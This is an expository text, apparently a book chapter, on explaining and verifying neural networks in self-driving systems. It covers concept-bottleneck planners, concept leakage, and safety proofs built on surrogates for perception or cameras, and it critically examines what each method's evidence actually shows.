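Rudin's objection to surrogates matters less when a tester checks every finding from the surrogate on the target network, or when the surrogate has a proven error bound. It applies fully when someone uses an average fidelity score as evidence of how the network reasoned in a particular case.

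### A concept layer inside a driving planner

Engineers who already have a trained network may not want to start again. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rebuilds only the network's last step. The researchers, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, call it the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

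The target network is a planner, which chooses the car's path. It does not see camera images. A separate perception system turns the sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, and the planner works from that list in four steps:

1. It generates 146 candidate paths.
2. It encodes the scene, then combines the result with each path to produce a list of numbers for that path.
3. A final layer turns each list into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.
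4. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two small networks. The first, a concept classifier, scores each path on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second calculates the reward from those scores. The researchers froze everything else and trained the two networks jointly. They trained the classifier to match labels for the type of scene and the reward network to choose the same path as the original planner. One version used 500,000 scenes and 8 concepts, and another used 3 million scenes and 10 concepts.

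In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's on every measure. These scores are averages for distance covered, collisions and closeness to a human driver's path, so they don't measure how often the two planners chose the same path. The explanations describe the rebuilt planner, and using them as evidence about the original would require knowing how often the two agree.

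The concept scores were much less accurate. Averaged over the concepts, precision was 23% and recall 77%, so the classifier found most of the true cases but raised many false ones. "Driving slowly" had an F1 score of 0.82, while "close to cyclist" scored almost zero. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor recognition of a concept can be useful because it may reveal something the planner has not learned to distinguish.

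The explanations are called "causally faithful" because the reward depends only on the concept scores. This justifies saying that the car stopped because of the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not that it stopped because it was approaching a stopped vehicle, since that score has a precision of 23%. The reward layer is also a neural network, so displaying the scores does not show how it combines them.

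### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver who could see the concept scores. They analysed three situations that surprised the driver.

The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the driver thought the zone was the cause. The display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", which in training meant within 3 metres. The driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car set off.

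In this case the researchers instead let the original reward layer choose the path and ran the concept classifier beside it. Because the decision did not pass through the concepts, the explanation was not guaranteed to be faithful. The evidence for the explanation is the driver's experiment. It is good evidence against the pick-up zone as the cause, but it changed the car's whole position, not just its distance from the parked vehicles.

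Elsewhere, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly the same pattern of scores and speeds.

This rules out the cone as a necessary cause. It doesn't show what in the scene raised the score, or whether the car would have continued if the score had stayed low. The bottleneck makes the second question easy to test, because an engineer can replay the scene, overwrite that one score for every candidate path, and see which path the system selects.

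The car stopped safely each time it approached a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclists, but the engineers had not configured the planner to take cyclists as input. The planner chose paths that would have hit them, and a separate backup system braked.

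The driver's caution was justified, but no one could have located the fault from the low score alone. Perception might have missed the cyclist, the planner might never have received the detection, or the concept classifier might have failed to learn the concept. The classifier's F1 score was almost zero, so it was likely to give a low concept score for any cyclist. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* credits the explanations with revealing the configuration fault, but finding it required the later analysis.

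CW-Net explains the planner, which takes perception's output as input, so CW-Net's scores are not evidence about the perception network. An assessor who read "close to cyclist: under 1%" as a missed detection would have wrongly blamed perception, the only component that worked. The scores also don't cover what happens after the planner. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but that fits only the phantom vehicle case among the three track cases.

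The concepts must come earlier in the pipeline to explain perception itself. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a concept bottleneck on visual features to predict driving commands. The concepts in such a model describe what the network extracts from the images, including what it gets wrong.

### What the online studies measured

Kenny and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped other people. They showed recordings of the three track cases to nine Motional drivers and engineers and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and stated their confidence. They then watched the same recording with the concept scores and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, meaning they switched to the correct reason, became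 more confident in it, or less confident in the wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions.

No group watched twice without explanations, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing. The researchers also used the three cases in which the explanations had already helped a driver.

A larger study did have a control group. It used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, half of which showed something surprising, such as the car stopping for no visible reason. Of 99 participants, 51 saw concept scores and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. After each recording the screen went blank, and participants answered questions about the car's inputs, the reason for its behaviour and what it would do in a changed situation. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with positive numbers favouring the concept scores.

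| Question about | Surprising recordings | Unsurprising recordings |
|---|---|---|
| The car's inputs | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| The reason for its behaviour | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Its behaviour in a changed situation | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The gains in surprising situations are large, but the scores might sometimes mislead people about routine driving. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations do no harm in ordinary situations, because none of those differences was significant after correction for the number of tests. However, a drop of 0.51 between groups of this size has a *p*-value of about 0.01 before correction.

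For safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the human happened to drive the way the planner had driven on the track. The study therefore shows that people can use concept scores to interpret a scene, but not that they can predict what a car will do when the planner controls it. Neither study tests whether the explanations are faithful, since a clear and plausible explanation can raise people's confidence even when it is false.

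### How a score can carry more than its name

A concept score can contain information that its name does not mention, which researchers call *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with a decision that should be "yes" if either of two concepts is true. Suppose a car should slow down if a pedestrian or a cyclist is close, and joint training produces these scores:

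| Scene | Score for "pedestrian close" | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, with or without a cyclist | 0.9 | Slow down |
| Cyclist only | 0.4 | Slow down |
| Neither | 0.1 | Continue |

With a threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian score is right in every scene. But the decision layer can learn to slow down whenever that score exceeds 0.3 and ignore the cyclist score. If a supervisor sees a pedestrian score of 0.4 in a scene with only a cyclist and correctly sets it to 0, the car no longer slows down, so an accurate correction has made the decision worse.

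Leakage arises because training rewards it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a *sufficient* representation, which keeps all the information about a concept, from a *minimal* one, which keeps no other information. Ordinary concept training pushes the scores towards sufficiency but does not directly penalise extra information, which can improve the decision.

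*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept each and showed that a concept's score can contain more than the concept. In jointly trained models, the score carried information about the answer beyond the concept's true value. Independently and sequentially trained models predicted the answer about as well as the true value did.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, and entropy, *H*. For a concept with true value *c* and score *ĉ*, and a correct decision *y*, the *concepts-task leakage* is

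CTL = (*I(ĉ; y)* − *I(c; y)*) / *H(y)*, or zero if this is negative.

If pedestrians and cyclists are each close in half of all scenes, independently of each other, the decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether a pedestrian is close provides 0.31 bits about the decision, while the leaky score provides all 0.81, so the leaky score's CTL is 0.62. A second measure, *interconcept leakage*, compares the information two scores share with the information the true concepts share.

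A model can be perfectly accurate and still have leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When all the predicted concepts were replaced with the true ones, one model did as well as a decision layer trained on the true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

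A low CTL is weaker evidence than a high one. The measure treats each concept separately, so it misses information that only a combination of scores carries. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest leakage scored 0.002, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An assessor therefore has to confirm that the decision passes through the concepts before interpreting the leakage score. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their own measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

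Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including too little weight on the concept labels, scores that can carry more information than the labels, and an incomplete list of concepts. At least two of these apply to CW-Net. Its first version distinguishes three directions, two speeds and three yes-or-no concepts, which allows 48 combinations. The planner has to rank 146 paths, so some paths must share a combination, and only finer differences in the scores can separate them. Those differences might reflect something relevant, such as how close the other vehicle is, or something unrelated. Kenny and colleagues do not report a leakage test that would show which.

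### Blocking leakage or allowing it

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before it reaches a decision layer trained on the true labels. In the pedestrian example, 0.4 and 0.1 both become "no", and the decision layer has to use the cyclist concept. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, confirmed that such models leak almost nothing, but found that they can lose a lot of accuracy:

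| Data set | Yes-or-no concepts | Graded concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes. A model given the true yes-or-no labels gets about 12% of the classes right, so the parts alone cannot identify most objects. The graded models reach over 70% with the same concepts, and most of that accuracy must come from information that the concept labels do not contain. All of these models predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy, so reporting concept accuracy alone would hide the difference.

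Marconato, Passerini and Teso proposed another remedy in *GlanceNets* (2022), which connects leakage with unfamiliar inputs. In a standard demonstration of leakage, researchers train a model to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, then use its two scores to sort the other digits into odd and even. None of these digits is a 4 or a 5, so the scores should be useless, but the sorting is more accurate than chance because the scores still contain some information about each digit's shape.

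A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder trained with some concept labels so that each latent variable follows one concept. It also rejects inputs that do not resemble its training data. In the demonstration, it would reject a 7 instead of passing on meaningless scores. This check does not help with familiar inputs, such as the cyclist in the pedestrian example. For those, the model's reliability depends on how well training has separated the concepts, which is as hard to establish as for any other disentangled representation.

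*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck discards information the decision needs. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the list lacks and stays separate from the part of the representation that an intervention changes. To encourage benign leakage, training adds a penalty for wrong decisions made after someone inserts the true concepts.

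The test used a bird-identification model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed values. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and correcting its concepts still improved its decisions. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the leak-free model.

These results counter the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. The explanation is still incomplete, because the accuracy gained over the leak-free model comes from values that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that the leak-free model is worse at its task. That is a good reason to use a leaky model for finding faults. But an auditor who must show that the detector decides by a written rule needs the leak-free model, or a separate argument that the unnamed values cannot override the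 rule. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a network to learn shortcuts.

### Whether a score responds to its concept

Even when leakage is prevented, a concept score can depend on the wrong part of the image. Alshami and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence for each concept fell inside the region annotators had marked for it. With one common method of tracing the evidence, the averages were 26% to 40% for birds and only 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part, where the parts are small. Other methods gave figures as high as 68% for birds, but never more than 10% on Pascal-Part.

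They also used synthetic bird pictures with one attribute swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than guessing. Alshami and colleagues suspect that the models memorise the usual set of attributes for each species. The labels make this more likely, because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, a common practice with this data set. A model can then recognise the species and fill in the attributes from that.

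A model can take the same shortcut with stop signs. Nearly all of them have a red face, eight corners and white lettering, so a model that recognises stop signs by any means can score all three concepts correctly. The three scores would then look like reasons for a decision that the network had in effect already made. To test for this, an engineer needs images that lack one of the features, such as a red octagon without lettering or a faded sign that is no longer red, and should check that only the score for the missing feature changes.

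### Concept probes and logical rules on a finished detector

Schwalbe's linear probes read concepts such as "eye" from one of a detector's inner layers without changing the detector. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) combined such probes with logical rules in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*. For the rule that every head must belong to a person, the probe finds heads, the detector finds people, and a short program checks whether their outputs satisfy the rule.

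Both reports are scores between 0 and 1, so the rule needs a graded form. In one common version of fuzzy logic, "if A then B" has the truth value min(1, 1 − *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. With a head score of 0.9 and a person score of 0.3, the rule is only 0.4 true, which suggests that the detector has missed someone. With a head score of 0.55 and a person score of 0.45, it is 0.9 true. Rounding at 0.5 would treat both cases as complete violations. In tests on object detectors, rule violations helped find detection errors, and graded logic worked slightly better than yes-or-no logic.

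A violation can also come from an error in the probe, or from an exception to the rule, such as a face on a poster. Probes are less reliable than a trained bottleneck. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. To use violations as alarms, engineers therefore have to count how many coincide with real errors, as they would for a rain monitor.

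Satisfying a rule is weak evidence of how the detector works. If the detector reports a person wherever the probe finds a head, its outputs are consistent with the rule, but it may have found the person by the legs. Changing the activations along the probe's direction and running the remaining layers would test whether the detector uses the concept. Koh and colleagues warn that it is unclear how to change one concept this way without disturbing others. A bottleneck with a separate score for each concept is meant to avoid this problem.

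Engineers can also use a program to learn the rules instead of writing them by hand. In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020) gave such a program the concepts found by probes and their positions, and it searched for logical rules that reproduce a network's decisions. For a network that recognises faces, the rules can require the nose to be above the mouth, a relation that AtomEx's scorecards cannot express. The learned rules are a surrogate, so engineers need to test their fidelity, but even high fidelity would not show that the network itself uses the positions.

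## Proving safety on a stand-in for the network or the camera

A logical rule can show whether a detector's outputs make sense for a single image. But keeping a car in its lane depends on hundreds of images in a row, and each steering decision changes what the camera records next. A safety proof therefore has to cover the whole loop of road, camera, network and steering. Nobody has a practical way to prove safety for a loop with a real camera and a large network, so engineers replace one or both with a simpler model and prove that the simplified system is safe. The proof applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that separate evidence shows the simplified and real systems behave alike.

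### The missing formula

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, divide a lane-keeping car into four functions. The car's state *x* is its position and heading. The camera *s* turns this state and the environment *e*, such as the light and the road surface, into an image. The network *h* estimates from the image how far the car is from the lane centre and at what angle. The controller *g* turns these estimates into a steering angle, and the physics of the car, *f*, determines the next state:

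*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *g*(*h*(*s*(*x*ₜ, *e*)))).

Engineers have formulas for *f*, *g* and *h*, although the one for *h* is enormous. They have none for *s*, because nobody can write down how every pixel depends on the car's position, the wear of the paint and the angle of the sun.

Verifying the network alone is not enough. Verification tools usually prove that the output stays acceptable when the pixels of one image change slightly, but images of the same lane at noon and at dawn differ by far more. Image size is another obstacle. LaneNet, the lane-detection network in this example, takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels. The largest images that Hsieh and colleagues had seen in a proof about a complete control loop were black and white and measured 16 by 16 pixels, and that proof relied on camera geometry written out by hand.

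### Lane keeping with a set of allowed estimates

Hsieh and colleagues replace both the camera and the network with a *perception abstraction*, a function that takes the true state and returns a set of possible estimates. For a car 0.9 metres from the lane centre, the set might contain every distance between 0.5 and 1.1 metres. The proof must show that the car stays safe whichever of these estimates the controller receives.

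The set is a contract between perception and the rest of the car. If the real camera and network never produce an estimate outside the set, in any state or environment, then whatever engineers prove about the abstract system also holds for the real one.

The test vehicle was a simulated electric cart travelling at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a condition that keeps the cart safe. The researchers define the tracking error as √(distance² + angle²) and require that it never grows from one step to the next, a tenth of a second later. A cart that starts up to 1.2 metres from the centre and 15 degrees (0.26 radians) off course has an error of at most 1.23. If the error never grows, the cart never gets more than 1.23 metres from the centre, and the lane boundary is at 2 metres.
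2. Divide the range of distances and angles into 40, 80 or 160 cells.
3. In each cell, run LaneNet on simulated images with known true states, and fit a linear formula that predicts its average estimate. The formula captures any bias, such as a tendency to place the cart too far left.
4. Around that average, draw the largest circle that contains no dangerous estimate, which is one that would make the controller steer so that the tracking error grows. An optimisation program finds the dangerous estimate closest to the average for any state in the cell, and the radius is set just below that distance.
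5. Use CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm that the controller's actual code meets the condition for every estimate in the circles.

The size of the circles comes from the safety requirement, not from LaneNet's errors. The abstract system is therefore safe by construction, and the remaining question is how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside the circles. Hsieh and colleagues call this share the *precision* and measure it on at least 300 images per cell. With probability 1 − *δ*, a sample of *N* independent images guarantees that

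true precision ≥ measured precision − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*N*).

For 300 images and *δ* = 0.1, the margin is 0.062. If 95% of the estimates in a cell fall inside the circle, the engineer can be 90% confident that the true precision is at least 88.8%. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so with 160 cells, as many as 16 of the limits could be wrong on average. To be 90% confident in all 160 limits at once, the engineer needs a margin of 0.111.

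Several of the 160 cells had a measured precision above 90%. Precision rose with smaller cells and when testing was limited to two-lane roads, but it was close to zero around the lane centre, because small errors matter more there. If we ignore the angle and assume the cart points straight ahead, a cart 90 centimetres left of the centre steers the right way as long as the estimate is also on the left, so LaneNet can be wrong by almost 90 centimetres. If the cart is only 5 centimetres left, an error of 6 centimetres can make it steer the wrong way. Such a mistake near the centre hardly matters for safety, and the low precision there disappeared when the researchers required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27. Precision remained low in the cells where the cart was far to one side and pointing further out.

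Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the complete system is safe in the cells with a precision above 90%. That is too strong, since up to one estimate in ten may fall outside the circle there. The controller makes ten decisions per second, so if the estimates were independent, the chance that all 30 in three seconds fell inside the circles would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, at 90% precision. An estimate outside the circle need not cause harm, because the cart can correct itself at the next step, but the proof doesn't cover that case. The researchers warn against reading the precision as the probability that the vehicle is safe.

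The map of precision is still useful because it shows where perception errors matter to the controller. This helps engineers decide whether to improve the network, change the controller or restrict the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to operate).

### From a set of errors to a distribution

A set of estimates doesn't include how likely each one is, so it can't show how likely an accident is. In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues replace the set with a probability distribution. Their main example is a robot that drives between rows of crops and hits the plants if it strays more than 0.228 metres from the middle.

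The researchers ran the robot's network on 350 simulated images for each of 121 combinations of position and heading, with different crops, growth stages and light. They calculated the mean and spread of the network's estimates for each combination and fitted polynomials that predict both for any other combination. In the simplified simulation, the robot receives a random estimate from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and spread. GAS then fits another polynomial that predicts the robot's next state from its current one over a complete time step, as a surrogate for the camera, network, controller and motion together.

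The researchers compared 10,000 runs of the surrogate with 1,000 runs of the original simulation. In 99 of 100 time steps, a statistical test found no difference in the share of robots that were still safe. Across five vehicles, the test found no difference in 97 to 100 steps, and the shares typically differed by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The surrogates were 3.7 times faster on average. Two of the five vehicles were aircraft systems that received the true state, so they did not test the model of perception errors.

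The surrogate passed the safety comparison but was wrong about how well the cart keeps to the centre. On a straight path, the cart's average final distance from the centre was 0.16 metres with the surrogate and 0.08 metres in the original simulation. Joshi and colleagues explain that the two models settled at slightly different positions near the middle of the safe range, where the difference had little effect on safety.

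GAS estimates the probability of an accident but proves no safety property. The paper proves that its results approach those of the original simulation with more data and more detailed polynomials, provided that the network's errors follow a normal distribution. But a network that occasionally mistakes a skid mark for a lane line makes rare, very large errors, to which a normal distribution would assign almost no probability. GAS also draws each step's error independently of the last. On a real drive, low sun that pushes one estimate to the left will probably push the next one left too, so the errors can add up instead of cancelling out.

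### A surrogate for a lidar detector

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) at the self-driving company Five AI replaced only the sensor and the detector, and kept the real planner. They trained small networks to imitate two lidar detectors, PIXOR and CenterPoint, in the CARLA simulator. For each real object near the car, the surrogate receives facts such as its position, its size and how much of it is hidden. It outputs the probability that the detector would find the object, and a distribution for the error in the detected position.

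In one test, the car follows a fast vehicle that suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. With PIXOR, the car braked hardest 13.5 seconds into the scenario, using its full braking power. The surrogate gave the same time and force. With a simpler surrogate that only added random noise to the true positions, braking peaked at 38% of full power after 19 seconds. PIXOR sometimes fails to detect the parked car, which delays braking, and a model without missed detections cannot reproduce that delay.

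The table compares CenterPoint, its surrogate and perfect perception on a much longer and more varied set of drives:

| | CenterPoint | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The surrogate closely reproduces the number of collisions but not the share of the route completed. CenterPoint sometimes reports an object that isn't there, such as a vehicle where there is only street furniture, and this disrupts the planner. The surrogate processes only real objects, so it never produces these false detections. A tester who relied on it would miss every case in which the car brakes for an object that doesn't exist, the error that Borg and colleagues judged hardest for a driver to counteract.

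Sadeghi and colleagues offer their surrogate as a testing tool, not as part of a proof. In the parked-car scenario, it cut the computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds, so testers can try many more scenarios. They can then run the real detector on any scenario in which the surrogate leads to a crash.

### What "probably approximately correct" promises

A statistical guarantee can connect a surrogate for a whole vehicle to the simulation it imitates. Suppose a car must always keep at least 0.2 metres from the vehicle ahead when that vehicle brakes. A list of numbers *θ* describes each scenario, including the speeds, the fog and the height of the sun. Let *ρ(θ)* be the smallest gap between the vehicles in the simulation, and *f(θ)* a small network's prediction of that gap. The engineer then

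1. simulates *K* new random scenarios and records the largest difference, *λ*, between *f* and *ρ*;
2. uses a verification tool to find the lowest value of *f* over the whole range of scenarios;
3. checks that this lowest value minus *λ* is at least 0.2 metres.

If the lowest prediction is 1.4 metres and *λ* is 1.0, the result is 0.4 metres and the check succeeds. If *λ* is 1.3, the result is 0.1 metres and the check fails, although the car may still be safe.

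The guarantee is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) because it contains two numbers. "Approximately" refers to the error rate *ε*, the largest share of scenarios in which the surrogate may be wrong by more than *λ*. "Probably" refers to the confidence, 1 − *η*, that the random sample was not misleading. The required sample size follows from the same calculation as for a test with no disagreements. For an error rate of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the engineer needs

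*K* ≥ ln(0.001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 688 scenarios.

The engineer can then be 99.9% confident that the car keeps its distance in at least 99% of scenarios. The 99.9% is the confidence in that bound, not the chance that the car is safe, and the car could still crash in one scenario in a hundred. Both percentages hold only for the sampled mix of scenarios, which may contain far more thick fog than a year of driving.

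This claim doesn't require the surrogate. If the check succeeds, the gap must have been at least 0.2 metres in all 688 simulated scenarios, and 688 safe runs are enough to justify the same statement about 99% of scenarios. The surrogate adds a description of how the gap changes with speed or fog, which the engineer can search for dangerous combinations. If *λ* stays large however long the small network trains, that is also a hint that the car behaves erratically.

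### Replacing only the camera

An *image generator* is a neural network that serves as a mathematical model of the camera. It takes a few numbers, such as the vehicle's position and heading, and produces an image. Engineers connect it to the network under test and analyse the two as a single network whose inputs are those numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The analysis includes the real network, so it can expose that network's faults, but only those that appear on generated images.

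Katz and colleagues used this approach for a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the generator received the aircraft's state and random numbers to vary the images. Such a proof covers every image the generator can make from a stated range of states and random numbers. It describes an aircraft that receives generated images, so it is relevant to a real aircraft only if the network responds to real images in the same way.

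Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the decoder of a variational autoencoder as the generator. They trained the autoencoder on camera images from a simulated track to compress each image's 5,120 pixels into eight latent variables. Training pulls the latent values towards a mixture of 16 normal distributions instead of one, which lets different kinds of image form separate clusters.

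They then take all the images paired with steering to one side, encode them as points, and enclose most of the points in a region with flat sides. A verification tool passes the whole region through the decoder and the steering network and calculates limits on the steering angle. If the limits exclude steering to the other side, the network steers correctly for every image the decoder can make from that region.

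Two steering networks passed all five checks of this kind, each in under a second. The researchers repeated the checks with autoencoders trained on images of varying brightness. NvidiaNet failed one check when the brightness varied between 80% and 120% of the original. ResNet18 passed them all at 60% to 140% but failed two at 50% to 150%.

These checks consider one image at a time and ignore the car's motion, so they cannot show that the car stays on the track. To extend the results to real images, they assume that the network's steering differs by at most *ε* between an image and its reconstruction. Under that assumption, as with any surrogate that has an error bound, a proof with a margin larger than *ε* also covers the real images whose reconstructions come from the region. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1% of the steering value. Engineers can measure the difference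 on a set of images, but this does not guarantee that it stays within *ε* on other images.

The definition of the regions weakens the result further because it sorts images by the network's own output. If the network steers left at a right-hand bend, that image helps define the region for left turns, and no check counts it as a mistake. Sorting the images by the steering that the simulator's autopilot recorded would avoid this.

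### A braking proof in three steps

Proving that a moving car is safe takes a further calculation, called *reachability analysis*. For each moment, engineers calculate a range that contains every state the car could be in. If none of these ranges includes a collision, the car is safe when it starts from any point they considered.

Take a car that is 9 to 10 metres behind a stopped vehicle, travels at 8 metres per second and makes a decision every half second. Its motion follows a simplified form of the braking model that Geng and colleagues use:

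new distance = distance − 0.5 × speed

new speed = speed − 0.5 × braking, or zero if this is negative.

The network chooses the braking after seeing a generated image. For every range of distances, a verification tool calculates the weakest and strongest braking that the network could choose. With invented limits, the proof looks like this:

| Time | Distance | Speed | Limits on braking |
|---|---|---|---|
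| 0 s | 9 to 10 m | 8 m/s | 5 to 6 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 5 to 6 m | 5 to 5.5 m/s | 6 to 7 m/s² |
| 1 s | 2.25 to 3.5 m | 1.5 to 2.5 m/s | 6 to 8 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 1 to 2.75 m | 0 m/s | |

Each lower limit on distance combines the shortest distance with the highest speed. At 1 second, for example, the limit is 5 − 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.25 metres. The car therefore stops at least 1 metre from the other vehicle for any starting distance between 9 and 10 metres. Simulation could test only some of those distances.

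Now suppose the tool can show only that the braking is between 3 and 8 m/s² at every step. The distance at 1.5 seconds is then between −0.75 and 4 metres. A negative distance means a collision, but this result doesn't prove that the car can crash, because the calculation combines worst cases that may never occur together. The verdict is "unknown", and the engineer can divide the starting range into smaller parts and try again.

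Extending the proof to a real camera requires a limit on how much less the network brakes on a real image than on the generated one. In the example, if the difference is at most 0.5 m/s² and the limits in the table also hold for the slightly wider ranges that result, the car stops at least 0.5 metres away. If the difference can reach 1 m/s², the lowest possible distance falls below zero and the proof fails. As in any proof on a surrogate, the limit on the difference has to hold for every frame, not just on average.

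### Removing the random inputs

Wide limits on braking are a common problem with image generators, and Geng and colleagues attribute them to the generators' random inputs. These inputs have no physical meaning, so engineers do not know which values are realistic and have to allow a wide range. The generator then produces many images that no camera would record, and the tool has to account for the network's reaction to all of them.

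Their *deterministic world model* takes only the physical state as input and always produces the same image for the same state. The researchers train it by comparing each generated image with a real one, giving more weight to the parts that matter to the controller. They find these parts by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the controller's output changes. Training also penalises any difference between the controller's outputs for the generated and real images.

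The model was tested on a braking task in CARLA and three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In the braking task, the calculated range for the safety margin was 0.48 wide on average, compared with 1.83 for a generator with random inputs. The average error in the brake command, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.123 to 0.025. The simulated cars' paths improved much less, differing from paths based on recorded camera frames by 4.5% of the range of possible states, compared with 5.3% for the other generator.

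Geng and colleagues also developed a way to choose how to divide the starting states. For each quantity, such as speed or distance, they run simulations from the two halves of its range and compare the controller's actions. They then split the range for which the actions differ most. On the pole-balancing task, this reduced the share of starting states without a verdict from 22% to 8% in the same computing time. On the braking task, 56% remained without a verdict after 800 seconds, although the controller was small and the images measured only 96 by 96 pixels.

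A verdict that the system satisfies or violates the requirement applies only to the system with generated images. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the step to the real system for future work. Part of the gain in tightness also comes with a loss of variation in the images. At the same distance from the same vehicle, a real camera records different images at noon and at dusk. Random inputs represent this variation badly, but a generator that makes one image per state doesn't represent it at all.

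### Images that the generator cannot make

A proof over generated images covers only images that the generator can produce. If no training image had a skid mark across the lane, the generator probably can't produce one, and the proof does not cover the network's output for such an image. A proof can also leave out distant signs, because autoencoders tend to omit small objects.

Parameshwaran and Wang present a theorem that finding the network's lowest output over a region of latent values is equivalent to finding it over the images the decoder makes from that region. This is true, but they extend the conclusion to the real images. That would follow only if the decoder could reproduce every real image exactly, and eight latent values can't describe every possible 5,120-pixel image.

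Engineers can reduce the gap by giving the generator inputs with a physical meaning, such as brightness or fog density. They can take the range of each input from the operational design domain and prove that the car brakes in time at every brightness in that range. They can also compare generated and real images at the same measured brightness, which they cannot do with random inputs that have no physical meaning. For runways and lanes, some researchers also calculate limits on the image from the geometry of the scene, although Geng and colleagues report that these methods struggle in less structured surroundings. Meaningful inputs do not help with factors that nobody listed. If the generator learns its inputs from images, engineers again face the problem of disentanglement, because they have to show that the brightness input changes only the brightness.

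Validation data from real images can fill part of the gap without a generator. Peper and colleagues (2025) use such data in verification through *interval Markov models*. A Markov model describes a system as a set of situations, with a probability of moving from each one to the next. In an interval model, engineers estimate a range for each probability from data, then calculate the worst result that the ranges allow.

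As an invented example, suppose a car has three chances to detect a stop sign, at 60, 40 and 20 metres, and runs the sign if it misses all three:

| Distance to the sign | Range for the probability of a miss |
|---|---|
| 60 m | 20% to 30% |
| 40 m | 5% to 10% |
| 20 m | 1% to 3% |

The probability of running the sign is then between 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.03, or between 1 and 9 in 10,000. If each range holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

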